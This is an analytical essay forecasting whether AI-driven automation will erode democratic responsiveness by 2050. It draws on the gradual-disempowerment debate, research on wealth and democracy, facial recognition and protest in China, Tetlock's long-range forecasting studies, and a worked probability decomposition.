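*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, probably the most detailed published criticism of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, argues that people will keep economic power because they will own the AI systems and receive the income even if AI does all the work. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 percent. Only dozens of people run the leading states and AI companies, so they could agree not to compete so fiercely that they all lost control. The essay also argues that people will deal with problems as they appear, since gradual change leaves time to understand them and AI could help.

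Its author guesses that if AI systems do what their users want, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) or an extreme concentration of power.

These objections are mostly about whether humanity as a whole would lose power to machines. The essay largely agrees with Kulveit and colleagues about ordinary citizens. It accepts that states will have less incentive to look after people whose labour is worth little, and that power could pass to a fairly small number of capital owners, executives and officials. Someone could therefore accept all its criticisms and still expect the median citizen to lose influence.

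Owning capital would protect median citizens only if they owned a good deal of it. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes British research finding that the highest earners held the most wealth and stood to gain most if AI raised returns on capital. Duvenaud doubts that even large owners are safe. English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth, and kings who had once held absolute power became figureheads.

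The economist Tyler Cowen also objected to Kulveit and colleagues' argument. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz answers that Cowen wrongly assumes people will control every AI system they own. Mowshowitz expects many owners to let their systems act independently, because owners who insist on approving each decision will lose to those who don't. He puts less weight than Kulveit and colleagues on the link between taxes and representation, and thinks ordinary people have little influence even now. He thinks the influence they do have comes largely from what they could do if rulers pushed them too far, such as rebelling or refusing to work.

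Perhaps the most useful of the criticisms for a forecast is that people can respond to problems as they appear. Voters would see unemployment rising and could demand a share of AI profits while they still had leverage. But they would have to act early, because a law that gives every citizen shares in AI companies should be easier to win in 2030, when the companies still need staff and customers, than in 2045.

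### Protest and divided elites

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out conflict. In their account, each problem makes the others worse and hardly anyone fights back effectively. Jedlička expects people who lose their jobs or autonomy to organise against a bloc of "AI loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the industry. Many of these opponents would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than nineteenth-century weavers were. He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union's stronger worker protections softening the shock there.

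One of Jedlička's examples is the 2023 American screenwriters' strike, in which writers won limits on studios' use of AI after 148 days. They won by refusing to write when studios still needed scripts, so the strike is better evidence of workers' power before automation than after it. He also grants that machine-breaking by the Luddites and the Swing rioters often had only short-lived direct effects.

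People without jobs could still protest, and they would have more time for it. Duvenaud argues that if 30 or 40 percent of people had nothing else to do, the state could not survive protests as effective as today's, so it would restrict them. It would also have less reason to let people move about freely, because nobody would need to get to work. Wiblin points out that the citizens who are supposedly losing power would then be stronger activists than ever. They could be both only if governments can suppress very large crowds cheaply.

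Disagreements within the elite could help citizens too. A politician who is losing to rivals can appeal to the public, as Britain's Liberals did when they extended the vote in 1884. But citizens are useful allies only if votes or protests can decide the contest, and a rival with obedient automated police could ignore both.

### Does wealth protect democracy?

Data from a much longer period support Przeworski and Limongi's finding that rich democracies last. Boix counts 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007. Half happened in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person (in 1996 dollars), another third in countries between $2,500 and $5,000, and none in countries above $10,000.

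Boix's explanation is that an extra dollar matters less to people who already have many, so the rich accept higher taxes more willingly as a country grows richer. He considers the objection that the twentieth century's low inequality, rather than income, might explain the pattern, and replies that wealthy countries have largely eliminated the severe poverty that used to contribute to riots and coups. He also cites a study of all sovereign countries since 1900, which found that high levels of development cancel the harm that inequality does to democratic stability.

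The data end in 2007, and the record since then is more mixed. V-Dem stopped classing Hungary as a democracy in its 2020 report, when the country's income was well above $10,000. Its elected government had rewritten the electoral rules and brought much of the press under friendly owners, without a military coup. Like Przeworski and Limongi's study, Boix's count misses the early stages of such a decline. It also can't show whether wealth alone is enough to sustain democracy, because most of the rich democracies also needed their people's work.

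### Who enforces an election?

South Korea is also far richer than Boix's threshold. On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Citizens and parliamentary staff got in their way, and many of the soldiers held back. A special forces commander did not drag lawmakers out, though he later testified that Yoon had told him to. Within three hours, 190 lawmakers had voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders passively.

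In a crisis like this, an election result or a court ruling has force only because particular people act on it. Automation would change what each of them can do:

| Who | What they can do today | What could change with automation |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Refuse to close a parliament or fire on a crowd | The few people who control the machines decide |
| Police | Arrest a former ruler, or decline to arrest the opposition | One instruction reaches every unit, with no officers to hesitate |
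| Judges | Rule against the government | Rulings still depend on whoever controls the police |
| Officials | Count votes honestly and expose fraud | Fewer people see the count or handle the records |

*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues that such changes could weaken parties, the rule of law and civil society, which earlier research calls a "protective belt" around democracy. It acknowledges that automated forces would still need people to maintain and supply them. Those people could also refuse to work, but their refusal would take much longer to disable an army than soldiers refusing to shoot.

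Armed machines could in principle be safer than soldiers. Engineers could build them to stop whenever a court or parliament withdrew authorisation, and such machines might have stopped enforcing President Yoon's 2024 martial law order in South Korea more reliably than his troops did. This would work only if no president could secretly have the software rewritten, so democracies would have to decide who may change it before they bought the machines.

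History suggests that people's political influence can depend more on whether their rights are enforced than on their economic usefulness. The US Constitution had guaranteed Black Southerners the right to vote since 1870, but in 1877 the federal government stopped using soldiers to protect them. Southern states went on holding elections but later introduced literacy tests and other rules that kept Black citizens from voting. Louisiana had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904. This happened even though Southern landowners needed Black labour as much as ever, which suggests that neither economic usefulness nor a written right to vote guarantees influence.

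### Facial recognition and protest in China

Surveillance is already making repression easier. By 2019, 64 of the 176 countries in the Carnegie Endowment's index were using facial recognition. The best evidence of its effect on protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), in which Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied China's prefectures, the level of government below the provinces. They found 9,267 protests, demands and political threats in news reports from 2014 to 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases by police and other security agencies from facial-recognition companies.

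They first asked whether unrest led to purchases. When they compared each prefecture with itself over time, one standard deviation more unrest in one quarter was followed by 0.20 standard deviations more purchases in the next. Some other local change might have caused both, so they also used differences in unrest that came from the weather. For instance, on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm could affect whether a local protest went ahead. This method gave a larger estimate of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

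Testing whether the technology reduced unrest was harder, because the places that bought most of it were the ones that expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where police already had more facial recognition. In simplified form:

Unrest = prefecture and quarter effects + a × AI + b × Weather + c × (Weather × AI) + e

AI is the amount of facial recognition that security agencies had bought by the previous quarter, and Weather is the unrest predicted from the weather. With all controls included, b is 0.95 and c is −0.27. In a prefecture with an average amount of AI, a one standard deviation increase in Weather raises unrest by 0.95 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more AI, it raises unrest by only 0.68 standard deviations, over a quarter less. Where police had also bought surveillance cameras, the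 effect shrank by over half.

Facial recognition bought by schools, hospitals and banks made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect some prefectures being richer or better run. A year after buying the technology, police departments were also hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. If a government needs fewer officers on the street, there are fewer who might refuse to act.

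The study is limited because the purchases were not random, although the weather nearly was, and some versions of the main estimate are significant only at the 10 percent level. Demands and threats are much milder than an uprising, and newspapers in China don't report everything. Beraja and his co-authors warn against concluding that AI is the main reason China is stable. The results also can't show what would happen in a democracy, where courts and voters can object to the cameras. They are still good evidence that even the AI of the 2010s could make protest easier to contain.

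### Keeping elections while policy drifts

Abolishing elections is difficult because many people have to break the law together, and any of them can refuse. Ignoring what voters want is much easier. Enforcers like those who stopped Yoon could not prevent this, because a parliament that declines to raise a tax has done nothing illegal. Judges would have nothing to strike down, and soldiers would have no order to disobey.

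Policy could drift far from what voters want. Suppose a country pays its citizens a dividend from AI profits that comes to 20 percent of national income. The economy grows by 10 percent a year, but parliament raises the dividend by 2 percent a year. After ten years each citizen receives about 22 percent more, but the dividend has fallen to 9.4 percent of national income. Most voters might have wanted to keep their original share. Opposition parties could promise to restore it, but they might drop the promise once elected if they depended on the same donors as the government or feared that AI companies would leave.

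For elections to constrain elites, voters would have to notice the problem, agree on a remedy and make it the main issue. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the researcher Rose Hadshar argues that economic and informational changes could concentrate power without a coup, and may be as dangerous as one. Losing economic power makes it harder for people to resist, and they may not realise that they should if they can't tell what is going on.

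Drift has limits, though, because a new party can campaign on an issue that established parties neglect. An issue that affects nearly everyone's income would be hard to keep out of an election. The risk of drift is greater on less visible questions, such as who may inspect an AI company's systems or how long its patents last.

### How long could institutions last?

Institutions can long outlast the conditions that produced them. Cheap imported grain began to ruin Britain's landed aristocrats in the late 1870s, but the House of Lords kept its power to block laws until 1911, and most hereditary peers kept their seats until 1999. Black men in Louisiana had less protection, but the constitution that removed most of them from the electoral rolls came only in 1898, about two decades after federal troops withdrew.

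Established democracies are probably more durable than new ones. Their parties are built around winning elections, their officers have spent whole careers under civilian control, and most of their citizens have never lived under another system. These habits probably could not preserve democracy for centuries if nobody with power had any other reason to keep it. But the forecast runs only to 2050. If machines take over most paid work by then, they will probably do so in the 2040s, which leaves less than a decade for institutions to decay.

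Most of today's rich democracies will therefore probably still choose their governments by election in 2050, even if automation is rapid. It is much less certain that those governments will be as responsive to citizens as they are now. If machines did most of the work by the early 2040s, it seems about as likely as not that elections, courts and protest would fail to make up for citizens' lost influence, because policy can drift within one or two terms of office.

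Automated policing could shorten these delays, because governments may adopt it long before companies replace most of their staff.

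## How well have people forecast politics decades ahead?

Very few people have recorded political forecasts 20 or more years ahead and then checked them. The best study of such forecasts covers only nuclear weapons and national borders. Experts predicted fairly well which countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 25 years, but they predicted border changes no better than educated people from other fields.

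### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe, rather than a more extreme or more cautious one.

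Forecasters can get a good (low) average score without skill if the events they forecast rarely happen, so researchers compare them with simple rules, such as always predicting no change.

### Nuclear weapons and borders

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected long-range forecasts from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years, so the last forecasts could be checked only in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

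Both groups judged how likely each of 21 possible nuclear powers was to declare that it had nuclear weapons and test one. India and Pakistan did so in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Nine of these happened, including the division of Sudan and Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory.

Tetlock counted people as experts if they said they had worked on the subject for a good part of their careers or, in 1997, had written about it. There were 4 nuclear experts in 1988, and 11 nuclear experts and 9 border experts in 1997. These are the average Brier scores:

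| | Experts | Non-experts | Always giving the average rate of change | Always predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Nuclear weapons, all periods | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
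| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Borders, all periods | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The average rate of change is a demanding comparison, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known how often changes would happen.

Experts gave the countries that went on to acquire nuclear weapons an average 72 percent chance of doing so within 25 years, compared with 9 percent for the countries that did not. Non-experts gave 52 and 13 percent. The experts' warnings were also more reliable. When they gave a country more than a 50 percent chance, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-experts.

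Experts gave an average probability of 37 percent to border changes that happened within 25 years and 14 percent to those that didn't. Non-experts did slightly better, with 41 and 14 percent. Errors grew 2.5 times faster over time for borders than for nuclear weapons. If that trend continued, border forecasts would be no better than answering 50 percent to every question soon after 50 years, though this extrapolates far beyond just three data points.

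Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the two subjects differ because scientists know what it takes to build a bomb, but nobody knows as firmly what makes a country break up. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. North Korea tested its first bomb nine years later.

The study has serious weaknesses, most of which it acknowledges. The samples were small, and participants more or less certified their own expertise and spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so someone who saw a 4 percent chance had to answer zero. Of all answers, 65 percent were zero. Tetlock chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

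The experts' advantage on nuclear weapons also depends on only three countries, and Pakistan tested its weapons a few weeks after India did. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, year and period as separate observations, although many concern the same country. The advantage is probably real, since it would have remained even if Iran had also built a bomb, but it is much less certain than the test results suggest.

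In the 1997 group, experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11 percent, and non-experts put it at 18 percent. Nobody used one, so the experts got better scores. If someone had used one before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 to the non-experts' 0.73. Forecasters who give a rare disaster a lower probability will score better until it happens, whether or not they understand the risk.

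### What Tetlock's earlier book found

Tetlock is better known for *Expert Political Judgment*, a 2005 book that people often wrongly cite as proof that experts predict no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Its questions typically offered three outcomes, such as whether a governing party would gain strength, lose power or stay about the same. Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts did slightly better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance, and far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. But simple formulas that assumed the recent past would continue did better than the experts.

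The book also did not show that forecasting more than five years ahead is hopeless, since hardly any of its forecasts looked that far. Tetlock added to the confusion by writing in 2015 that experts' accuracy had "declined toward chance five years out", when the decline was modest. According to the figures in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, experts' forecasts for the next year or two accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in outcomes. Their longer forecasts, mostly for three to five years, still accounted for about 13 percent, but non-experts' longer forecasts did about as well.

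How forecasters thought mattered more than what they knew. Those who applied one big idea to everything did worse than those who combined many smaller ones. When events surprised them, the first group changed their minds by only 19 percent as much as probability theory required, compared with 59 percent for the second. This is a reason to be wary of forecasts that explain all of politics by economic leverage, or all of it by elections.

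The more flexible thinkers were especially prone to assigning too much probability to detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some participants how likely Canada was to break up, then asked again using many detailed scenarios. The probabilities of the scenarios should have added up to 100 percent, but their sum averaged 158 percent across participants and 209 percent among the flexible thinkers. People who imagine many ways AI could change politics may make the same mistake, because each story sounds plausible by itself.

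### Why older forecasts teach so little

Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the article for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had hoped to learn from forecasts made decades ago. He gives seven reasons why he learned little.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 was that automation would progress by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it is unclear whether a chess computer would count. Others were precise, but nobody had collected the right data. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, and the researchers who tried to check it found two sources with different figures, one of which covered only people aged 15 and over.

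Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so a confident mistake looks the same as a hesitant one. It is usually impossible to compare their forecasts with those of a simple rule, which would help show whether the questions were easy. They had little reason to be careful, since they apparently never went back to check even their famous studies. When some forecasters did better than others, the studies could seldom show why. Success on old questions may not carry over to the questions people ask now.

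Forecasts can be scored incorrectly even when the data exist. A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women in work in 1990 at 55.2 percent, and the true figure was 58.5 percent. A study that Muehlhauser commissioned treated this as a forecast of when the share would reach about 55 percent, and marked it wrong because that had first happened in 1985.

### Democracy in 1984 and automation in 1964

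In *Will More Countries Become Democratic?* (1984), Samuel Huntington noted that scholars had been optimistic about democracy's spread in the 1950s, turned pessimistic after many new democracies failed, and recently become hopeful again. He concluded that, with a few exceptions, democracy might have spread about as far as it could. *Rethinking Huntington's Third Wave* (2010) quotes him calling the likelihood of democratic development in Eastern Europe "virtually nil".

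The fall of communist governments across Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised leading scholars. Larry Diamond, Juan Linz and Seymour Martin Lipset had left every communist country out of a large study of democratisation, published that same year, because they saw little prospect of change there.

Huntington knew the subject, and the wave of democratization was already ten years old when he doubted it would go much further. In *Democracy's Third Wave* (1991), he counted at least 30 countries that had become democracies between 1974 and 1990. He explained that Soviet control had been the main obstacle in Eastern Europe and that democracy spread quickly once that control ended, but he asked who in 1985 could have foreseen what Mikhail Gorbachev would do. A forecaster can therefore understand what keeps a political system in place and still be badly wrong, because a single leader may remove that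 support.

Huntington was more cautious in 1991, writing that social science couldn't reliably predict what would come next. He mentioned the possibility of a technocratic "electronic dictatorship" but attached no date or probability to it, so nobody can score it as a forecast, even though it may now seem far-sighted.

In March 1964, twenty years before Huntington's article, a group of American academics, writers and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The group, which included the chemist Linus Pauling, warned that machines would soon produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour, and that the link between jobs and incomes was breaking (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964). It said the country faced "unprecedented economic and social disorder" without radical measures,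 including an adequate income for everyone as a right.

The committee's evidence was that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year since 1960, unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent, and discouraged people were giving up looking for work. Private industry had also created, through its own efforts, only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962.

By 1966 unemployment was below 4 percent. The American economy had 69 million jobs when the committee wrote and about 137 million in 2000. Labour force participation rose from about 59 to 67 percent over the same period, mostly because more women took paid work. The sociologist Daniel Bell, quoted in the encyclopedia article *The Triple Revolution*, later called the cybernetic revolution "illusory" because the jump in productivity that the committee expected had never happened.

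The committee seems to have mistaken a few years of weak demand for a permanent change. Its political forecast is harder to judge. A generous reader could count the riots in Los Angeles in 1965 and Detroit in 1967 as the disorder it predicted, even though unemployment was falling at the time.

This is a good reason not to read too much into a few years of economic figures, including the reassuring ones from 2026. But it gives little reason to dismiss today's forecasts of automation, because AI can now do a great deal of what office workers did in 1964, when computers could do very little of it. People also remember these two forecasts partly because they failed. As Muehlhauser points out, anyone can list a few famous failures to argue that long-range forecasting is impossible, or a few successes to defend it.

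### Do experts exaggerate threats to democracy?

Huntington was too pessimistic about democracy, and more recently political scientists have been too pessimistic about it in the United States. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Andrew Little checked their forecasts, collected in Bright Line Watch's surveys, for 69 events that would have been bad for American democracy, such as election disputes that led to more than ten deaths. On average, the experts gave these events a 45 percent chance, but only 22 percent of them happened. The gap was wider in October 2024, when the figures were 44 percent and 11 percent.

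| Chance that an expert gave | How often the event happened |
|---|---|
| Under 10% (5% on average) | 3% |
| 40–50% | Less than 25% |
| Over 90% | 61% |

Taking the median of all the experts' answers helped, but didn't remove the pessimism. Of the 40 events with a median forecast below 50 percent, one happened. Of the 16 with a median above 75 percent, 13 happened. The overall total implies that only one of the 13 events with medians in between happened. Bad events that most of these experts considered somewhat more likely than not have usually not happened, but those they were nearly sure of usually have.

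Individual experts had an average Brier score of 0.20, not much better than answering 50 percent every time. The median forecast scored 0.17, or 0.10 after Little adjusted the forecasts for pessimism. The adjustment would probably help less with new events, because he fitted it to these.

All 69 events date from before Donald Trump's second term, which has put more strain on American institutions. In November 2024, experts were nearly certain that the administration would suspend at least one prosecution over the 2020 election or the attack on the Capitol. The adjustment hardly changed that forecast, and Trump ordered the remaining Capitol cases dropped on his first day. The experts also saw a 50 percent chance that the Senate's parliamentarian would lose her job by June 2025. The adjustment cut this to 14 percent, and she kept her job. Two events are weak evidence, but they fit the earlier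 pattern.

Pessimism could also affect how people judge a forecast about 2050. Little and a colleague, Anne Meng, have argued that democracy ratings may have fallen around the world partly because the experts who supply them have become gloomier. The forecasting results are not a direct test of this, but the experts who rated American democracy lowest were also the most pessimistic and least accurate forecasters. If Little and Meng are right, V-Dem's index could fall by 0.10 without democracy getting that much worse. The effect may not be large, though, because specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic group, and V-Dem relies heavily on specialists in each country.

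### How predictable is 2050?

Parts of the 2050 question resemble the nuclear forecasts. Whether a country holds competitive elections usually changes slowly, and researchers know many of the warning signs. Forecasters can probably tell that a country whose president is packing the courts is at greater risk of losing competitive elections than Denmark is. A forecast that Denmark will keep holding them would probably be right.

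Responsiveness is more like borders because it depends on bargaining among parties, donors and voters, and no body of knowledge about it is as firm as nuclear engineering. Nobody has a track record of forecasting it 25 years ahead. Political scientists and AI researchers each know part of the subject, but neither group has shown that its knowledge improves forecasts of how AI and politics will interact.

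The effect of automation on responsiveness is even harder to predict, and the question is most like the one about nuclear war. No country has ever automated most of its work, so there is no base rate. The effect may also depend on a few people's decisions, such as whether a president replaces police officers with machines, and these could be as hard to foresee as Gorbachev's. If responsiveness holds up until 2040, forecasters who dismissed the danger will have better scores, but their scores will be weak evidence about the following decade. Given how past forecasts have fared, anyone who gives the causal claim a 95 percent or 5 percent chance is more confident than the evidence allows.

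Forecasters may also be wrong about many countries at once, because much the same AI systems will be available in most of them. A forecaster in 1997 could misjudge North Korea and still be right about Brazil, but one who now misjudges how fast AI improves, or how readily governments adopt it, will probably make the same mistake about nearly every democracy.

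## How can one put a probability on an outcome in 2050?

Forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. Nobody has one for automation's effect on responsiveness. There are base rates for the survival of democracy, and they are a reasonable place to begin, although survival is not the same as responsiveness.

### Which past cases are comparable?

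States first appeared about 5,000 years ago, and nearly all were dictatorships until the past two centuries. Some ancient Greek cities were roughly democratic, but only for a couple of hundred years. From this record alone, someone might give a 4-in-5 chance that a much smaller share of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now than today.

The trouble is the reference class, the set of past cases from which one takes the base rate. Most of those 5,000 years belong to farming societies, which may tell us little about industrial ones. If one counts only industrial countries, democracy is common. If one goes back further than the first states, dictatorship starts to look like the exception. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that before about 12,000 years ago people lived in small groups in which everyone took part in decisions. (Other researchers think many early foraging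 societies were larger and less equal than that.)

The count also depends on what one calls a democracy. The political scientist David Stasavage finds that councils and assemblies limited rulers in a fair number of premodern societies, especially where states were small and weak. These arrangements died out as states grew, rulers found new ways to monitor what people produced, and moving away became harder. AI makes monitoring much easier, so Stasavage's history is a better argument for pessimism than the count of years.

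One could also ask how often a social trend that has lasted two centuries continues for much longer. Witch-hunting in Europe spread in the sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth, while Christianity and Islam have lasted well over a thousand years. There are examples of both outcomes, so estimating the frequency would require a systematic count.

Modern democracies are a closer match. Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, a blog analysis, finds that about 25 percent of new democracies become dictatorships within ten years, while every democracy that reached age 50 was still a democracy ten years later. Treisman (2023), in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, concludes that low incomes and young institutions explain recent backsliding well, and that its pace is not historically unusual. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022)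 adds that democracies that backslide have survived more often than they have broken down. This evidence is more reassuring about Denmark than about the United States, whose sharp decline in 2025 came after Treisman wrote and fits neither of his explanations, since the country is rich and its institutions are old.

A perfect record also doesn't mean the risk is zero. Suppose 30 old democracies have all survived a decade. If their outcomes were independent, that record would be consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a failure rate of up to about 10 percent a decade. But democracies tend to fail in clusters, as the blog points out, so 30 countries may provide only as much evidence as 10 independent cases. The record would then be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 percent.

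Choosing among these classes requires a theory of what sustains democracies. If wealth sustains them, today's rich democracies are the right comparison for 2050. If they depend on the need for workers, automation could make the farming societies relevant again. We can't use the base rate to decide which theory is right, because that is the question the forecast is about.

### From a thousand years to 24

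A simple formula converts a yearly chance into a chance over a longer period:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

Here f is the chance that the event happens in any one year, T is the number of years, and P is the chance that it happens at least once. The formula holds only if f never changes. An 80 percent chance over a thousand years implies a yearly chance of about 0.16 percent, and a chance of 3.8 percent over the 24 years to 2050. If the thousand-year figure were 65 percent, the 24-year figure would be 2.5 percent. By the same formula, a new democracy, which has a 25 percent chance of failing within ten years, has about a 50 percent chance of failing within 24.

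So the result depends almost entirely on where one starts, and the assumption of a constant f is plainly wrong, since democracies get safer with age. Automation might also concentrate much of a millennium's risk in a few decades. If the next 24 years are as dangerous for democracy as the following 976 combined, an 80 percent chance over the whole thousand years implies a 55 percent chance by 2050, rather than 3.8 percent.

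The formula also treats the first decline as final. Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022) shows that democracy declined around the world in the 1930s and again in the 1960s and 1970s, and recovered both times. A guess about where democracy will stand in a thousand years is therefore little help in predicting whether it will decline temporarily before then. Long history is a good reason not to assume that democracy is permanent, but we can't derive a probability for 2050 from it.

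### Breaking the question into parts

A better method is to split the forecast at the point where people disagree most. Let A stand for deep automation, meaning that machines do most of today's paid work, or most policing and soldiering, early enough to affect politics by 2050. A fall means a measurable drop in responsiveness with automation as a main cause. The vertical bar means "given":

P(fall) = P(A) × P(fall | A) + P(no A) × P(fall | no A)

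Suppose deep automation has a 50 percent chance. Suppose also that a fall is 50 percent likely if it happens and 10 percent likely if it doesn't, since narrower automation could still weaken some citizens. The total is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 30 percent. These inputs are only illustrations. The table shows what happens when the first two change and the 10 percent stays fixed:

| Chance of deep automation | Total if a fall is 30% likely given deep automation | Total if 50% likely | Total if 70% likely |
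|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 28% |
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| 80% | 26% | 42% | 58% |

The earlier estimate gives a little under a 40 percent chance that machines will do most paid work by 2050. Under the middle column's assumption, that implies a probability of about 26 percent for the outcome. The estimate could be too high for this calculation, because some of the automation might come too late to matter, or too low, because governments could automate their police before machines do most paid work.

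The table also shows disagreements that a forecaster's total would hide. An economist who expects slow automation but fears its effects (30 and 70 percent) arrives at 28 percent. An AI researcher who expects fast automation but trusts elections (80 and 30 percent) arrives at 26 percent. Their totals are close, but they disagree about both the speed of automation and its effects, so different evidence would change their minds.

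### Mistakes that distort the total

A forecaster who splits the question further, for instance into the seven premises of the pessimistic argument, has to account for how each step changes the probability of the others. Suppose that, after deep automation, responsiveness falls only if a small group owns the machines and elections fail to counter the owners' influence. Giving each condition a 60 percent chance and multiplying them as if they were independent yields 36 percent. But a small group of very rich owners would have more money to spend on politicians, which would make elections more likely to fail. If elections fail 80 percent of the time when ownership is concentrated and 30 percent when it isn't, they still fail 60 percent of the time overall, but the chance that both conditions hold is 48 percent.

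Concentrated ownership could also make elections less likely to fail, because voters may fight harder when a few families own everything. If elections failed only 45 percent of the time under concentrated ownership, the chance of both would be 27 percent. Estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have already happened accounts for effects in either direction.

Pessimists also tend to leave out the possibility that responsiveness rises. *Scenarios for 2040*, by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates American intelligence agencies, describes a world in which new technology raises incomes, eases social divisions and renews trust in democratic institutions. It is a scenario with no probability attached, but a forecast should have room for it. Here is one way to extend the example:

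| Responsiveness by 2050 | With deep automation | Without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls, with automation a main cause | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Changes little, or falls for other reasons | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| Rises | 25% | 15% | 20% |

Including the bottom row makes a forecaster check whether an argument for "big changes" is specifically an argument for a fall in responsiveness. Very capable AI makes both the top and bottom rows more likely.

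The middle row can include falls in responsiveness that automation did not cause. If these make up 15 of its 50 points, the chance of any fall is 45 percent, and reporting that as the risk from automation would overstate the risk by half. The decline of democracy already under way could cause such falls without AI. According to Our World in Data, the world's average score on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, weighted by population, dropped from 0.49 in 2012 to 0.38 in 2025. Extending that trend to 2050 and attributing it to AI would be a mistake.

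Finally, a forecaster can count the same persuasive story several times. Suppose a forecaster starts at 30 percent and reads five arguments, each of which would double the odds on its own. If the arguments were independent, the odds would rise 32-fold and the probability would reach 93 percent. If all five were versions of one argument, the odds should only double, which gives 46 percent. Kulveit, Amodei, Carvalho and von Knebel differ in many details but all start from the idea that rulers have looked after people because they needed them. If that idea is wrong, much of what they say is wrong too, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than four independent arguments would be. The same is true of optimists who all rely on better-informed voters.

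### What forecasters have said so far

The forecast closest to this question comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's ninth wave, from May and June 2026. Respondents forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), which rates countries' democracy from 0 to 10, will classify as authoritarian in 2040. It now classifies two of them that way, China and Russia.

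The median expert and the median superforecaster expected little change. Assuming that AI would match or surpass the best humans by 2030, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that at least two of the other eight countries would join China and Russia, and a 5 percent chance that at least three would. The eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. If all eight had the same chance and their outcomes were independent, the 25 percent figure would imply a chance of about 12 percent for each country. That is surprisingly high for a country like Canada, though the experts probably had India and the United States in mind.

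This is a conditional forecast, meaning a probability given that something else happens. It doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because a world with very rapid AI progress may differ in other ways as well. For instance, governments in that world may already have stopped restraining powerful companies. The experts who gave higher numbers did have AI's effects in mind, but they wrote about surveillance, censorship and repression, so the survey is better evidence about automated policing than about lost jobs.

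The EIU calls a country authoritarian only at a score of 4 or below, so a democracy could also decline a long way without meeting the survey's threshold. On Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts without betting money, 55 forecasters expected the United States to score 7.08 in 2040. That figure appears beside Metaculus' *What fraction of the world's population will live in a democracy* (2021), where 29 forecasters expected 52.5 percent in 2040. The choice of index also matters. Democracy Without Borders' *Democracy stabilizes globally after eight years of decline, EIU says* reports that the EIU's global average rose slightly in 2025, a year in which V-Dem's data show more than 40 countries becoming more autocratic.

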